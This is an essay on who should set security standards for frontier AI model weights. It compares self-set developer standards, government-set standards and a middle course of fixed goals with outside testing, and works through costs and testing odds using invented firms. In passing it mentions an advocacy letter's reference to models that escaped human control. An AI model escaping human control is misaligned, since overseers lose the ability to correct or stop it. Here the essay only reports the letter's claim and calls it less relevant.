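A requirement's precision doesn't depend on who writes it. For example, the invented firm Marlow promised to give no more than 40 employees access to its weights. That rule was as precise as any government's, but it bound only Marlow.

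### The case for letting developers decide

*Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The delay in NIST's control overlays supports this view.

But rapid change is a better argument against fixed controls than against fixed goals. RAND's descriptions of attackers have not changed since 2024. A goal defined by an attacker's budget also becomes somewhat stricter without being rewritten, because $1 million buys a more dangerous attack once AI agents can do much of the hacking.

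Developers also know their own systems better than any official does. This is a strong reason to let them decide where to keep encryption keys or how to divide a network. It has little bearing on which attackers they should plan for, since a government's intelligence agencies probably know more about that.

Publishing a developer's security controls would help attackers, but officials can read the details in confidence, as nuclear regulators do.

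Secrecy also undermines what may be the best argument for self-set standards, that disclosure exposes the firms with weak security. If customers, journalists and investors can see that one firm is far behind, it may improve without being ordered to. They cannot see this if the firm has redacted the revealing details. The more a developer relies on secrecy for its security, the less public pressure can achieve, and the more that security needs to be checked by someone with access to the full text.

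Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes how such pressure might work. Much of SB 53 legally requires practices that major companies already claim to follow, which levels the playing field. Start-ups may then adopt the same practices because customers, investors and acquirers come to expect them. In the six-firm example, this could move the firms at level 2 to level 3.

Customers probably put less pressure on firms over weight security than over most other qualities of a product. A customer who buys a coding assistant suffers if it writes bad code, but may lose nothing if criminals copy the model and use it to attack a hospital abroad. The hospital can't put pressure on the firm by withholding its business if it isn't a customer.

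Disclosure could still help lawmakers. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves room for experiments while giving the state the data it needs to respond to new risks. But SB 53 provides less data on theft than the article suggests, because developers usually have to report stolen weights only after someone has been hurt.

### The case for taking the decision away from them

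The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations wrote to the US Senate on 16 September 2026 (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, and to make independent audits mandatory. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, so the demands have support beyond AI safety specialists.

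The letter argues that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies are following best practices, or even their own commitments. Redacted frameworks make this a serious problem for weight security. The letter's references to products that endangered users and models that escaped human control are less relevant, and it does not mention the theft of weights.

In the case of model weights, the stronger argument is that a developer that loses its model bears only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to pay for protection. A law that punishes broken promises makes this worse, because developers can reduce their legal risk by promising less. Both problems remain even if every developer is honest and competent.

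ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that, in the past two years, the three leading developers have all retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, with no outside standard to prevent it. Anthropic's exclusion of more insiders in May 2025 fits this description, although the company gave a plausible reason for it. ARI also states that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is true of the state laws, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity.

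The main difficulty is that a government can also choose badly or change its mind. The Commerce Department, for example, withdrew its security conditions for exported weights before companies had to meet them. The letter proposes no particular level of security, so Congress or an agency would have to choose one while the same companies lobbied over it.

### How the minimum gets into law

The least careful firms may have more influence over legislation than over the courts. The measures most widely accepted in CSIS's nine frameworks are a published safety framework, risk assessment, risk mitigation and transparency. CSIS found that these amount to "the minimum common denominator agreeable to stakeholders".

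The bills' history shows how this happens. California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators dropped a ban on deploying high-risk models. CSIS suggests that SB 53 then had a "lock-in effect", with bills elsewhere quickly moving towards California's milder text. Illinois is a partial exception because it kept its compulsory audit.

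CSIS explains that the frameworks developed together, with many of the same experts, companies and advocacy groups involved in several of them. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, similarly thought that the laws of California, New York and Illinois appeared to be intentionally coordinated. A tribunal could easily mistake the similarity between the frameworks for independent agreement on what diligence requires. The similarity is good evidence of what was politically possible, but weaker evidence that the measures are sufficient. CSIS cites an assessment by SaferAI, a group that rates developers' risk management, in which the best company scored only 34 per cent.

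Developers may also agree on a common standard without a law. In October 2026 the White House and some leading companies published a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves other governance questions open.

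The level of any such standard would depend heavily on how the firms made decisions. If all six invented firms had to consent, the two at level 2 could block anything higher, and the newcomer could later hold everyone to level 1. If a majority could decide, the firms at levels 3 and 4 could impose level 3, even after the newcomer joined. But firms that lost the vote could leave a voluntary scheme, so the decision would bind them only if membership were compulsory.

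One model is FINRA, the industry body that regulates US securities brokers under federal supervision. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the administration might soon converge on a similar body for frontier AI, and that its effectiveness would depend on design choices then being made. One of the most important of those choices is whether a careless firm could veto the security level or opt out of it.

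### A fixed goal, free controls and outside tests

Under a middle course, the government would name the attackers that developers must be able to stop, developers would choose their own controls, and outsiders would test the result. ARI (2026) has proposed something close to this, with federal minimum standards that define when a published safety framework is adequate, and independent assurance that developers meet them.

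A fixed goal addresses the incentive problem because a developer could no longer reduce its duty by promising less or by pointing to a careless rival. A developer that chooses its own controls can use its knowledge of its systems and adapt quickly, though the difficult part is testing whether those controls meet the goal.

At level 3, testers can imitate the attacker fairly realistically. RAND's level-3 attackers have up to $1 million to spend, so a full staged attack might cost about that much. But one failed attack would not prove much. If such attackers would succeed one time in five, a single test would miss the weakness 80 per cent of the time, and three independent tests would all miss it about half the time. A 95 per cent chance of at least one success would require 14 tests, costing about $14 million. Testers should therefore inspect the controls as well as stage attacks.

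At level 4, a single realistic test could cost $10 million, and a private team would still lack a state's infrastructure. Inspectors would therefore have to look mostly for particular protections, such as isolated storage and hardware limits on output. As the target security level rises, developers lose some of their freedom to choose controls because nobody can easily test the resulting security.

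A government might sensibly start at level 3 even if the risk called for level 4, and take responsibility for helping developers defend against foreign intelligence agencies in the meantime. In a hypothetical case, moving from level 2 to level 3 costs a developer $40 million a year, and testing costs $3 million.

| Developer's present level | Extra cost per year | Effect on its position |
|---|---|---|
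| 2 | $43 million | Loses the savings it made by protecting its weights less |
| 3 | $3 million | Competitors can no longer undercut it by staying at level 2 |
| 4 | $3 million | Still spends more on security than the law requires |

A careful firm already at level 3 pays a little to prove it, and its careless competitors lose a $40 million advantage. The $43 million bill is substantial but bearable for a company with revenue of $2 billion, at about 2 per cent of that revenue.

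The firm at level 4 has the most reason to be dissatisfied, because it gets no credit for its extra protection. It might drop to level 3, which would turn the minimum into a maximum. Keeping negligence law in force would make that less likely, because a court could still find that a firm with an especially dangerous model should have done more. ARI also opposes treating compliance as immunity from lawsuits.

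Ball (2025) proposes a different bargain. Developers could opt in to certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, and in return they would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This would attract some firms that oppose regulation, but the least careful could stay out. The protection also has little to do with theft, because it covers only misuse by customers.

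There may not be enough qualified testers at first. ARI found that no independent private market for this work exists yet, and wants the government to do the testing until one develops. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the outside audits and comparable reports in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on prerequisites that the proposal does not state. For weight security, testers would need an agreed method, security clearances and access to the developer's systems before a deadline could have much effect.

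Once private testers exist, developers should not choose their own. A careless developer would have good reason to pick the most lenient tester, which would give testers who wanted its business a reason to be lenient. The competition to do less would then move from developers to testers. A regulator could prevent this by assigning testers and charging developers a standard fee.

The newcomer at level 1 is the hardest case. If its revenue is only $200 million, a bill of at least $43 million would take more than a fifth of it, and the company might close or move abroad. SB 53 exempts small developers from its framework rules. A similar exemption here would avoid this problem, but it would leave a model as dangerous as any other with almost no protection. A government that wanted both small developers and secure weights would probably have to pay for part of the security, or let them keep their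 weights in a shared data centre that already met the goal.
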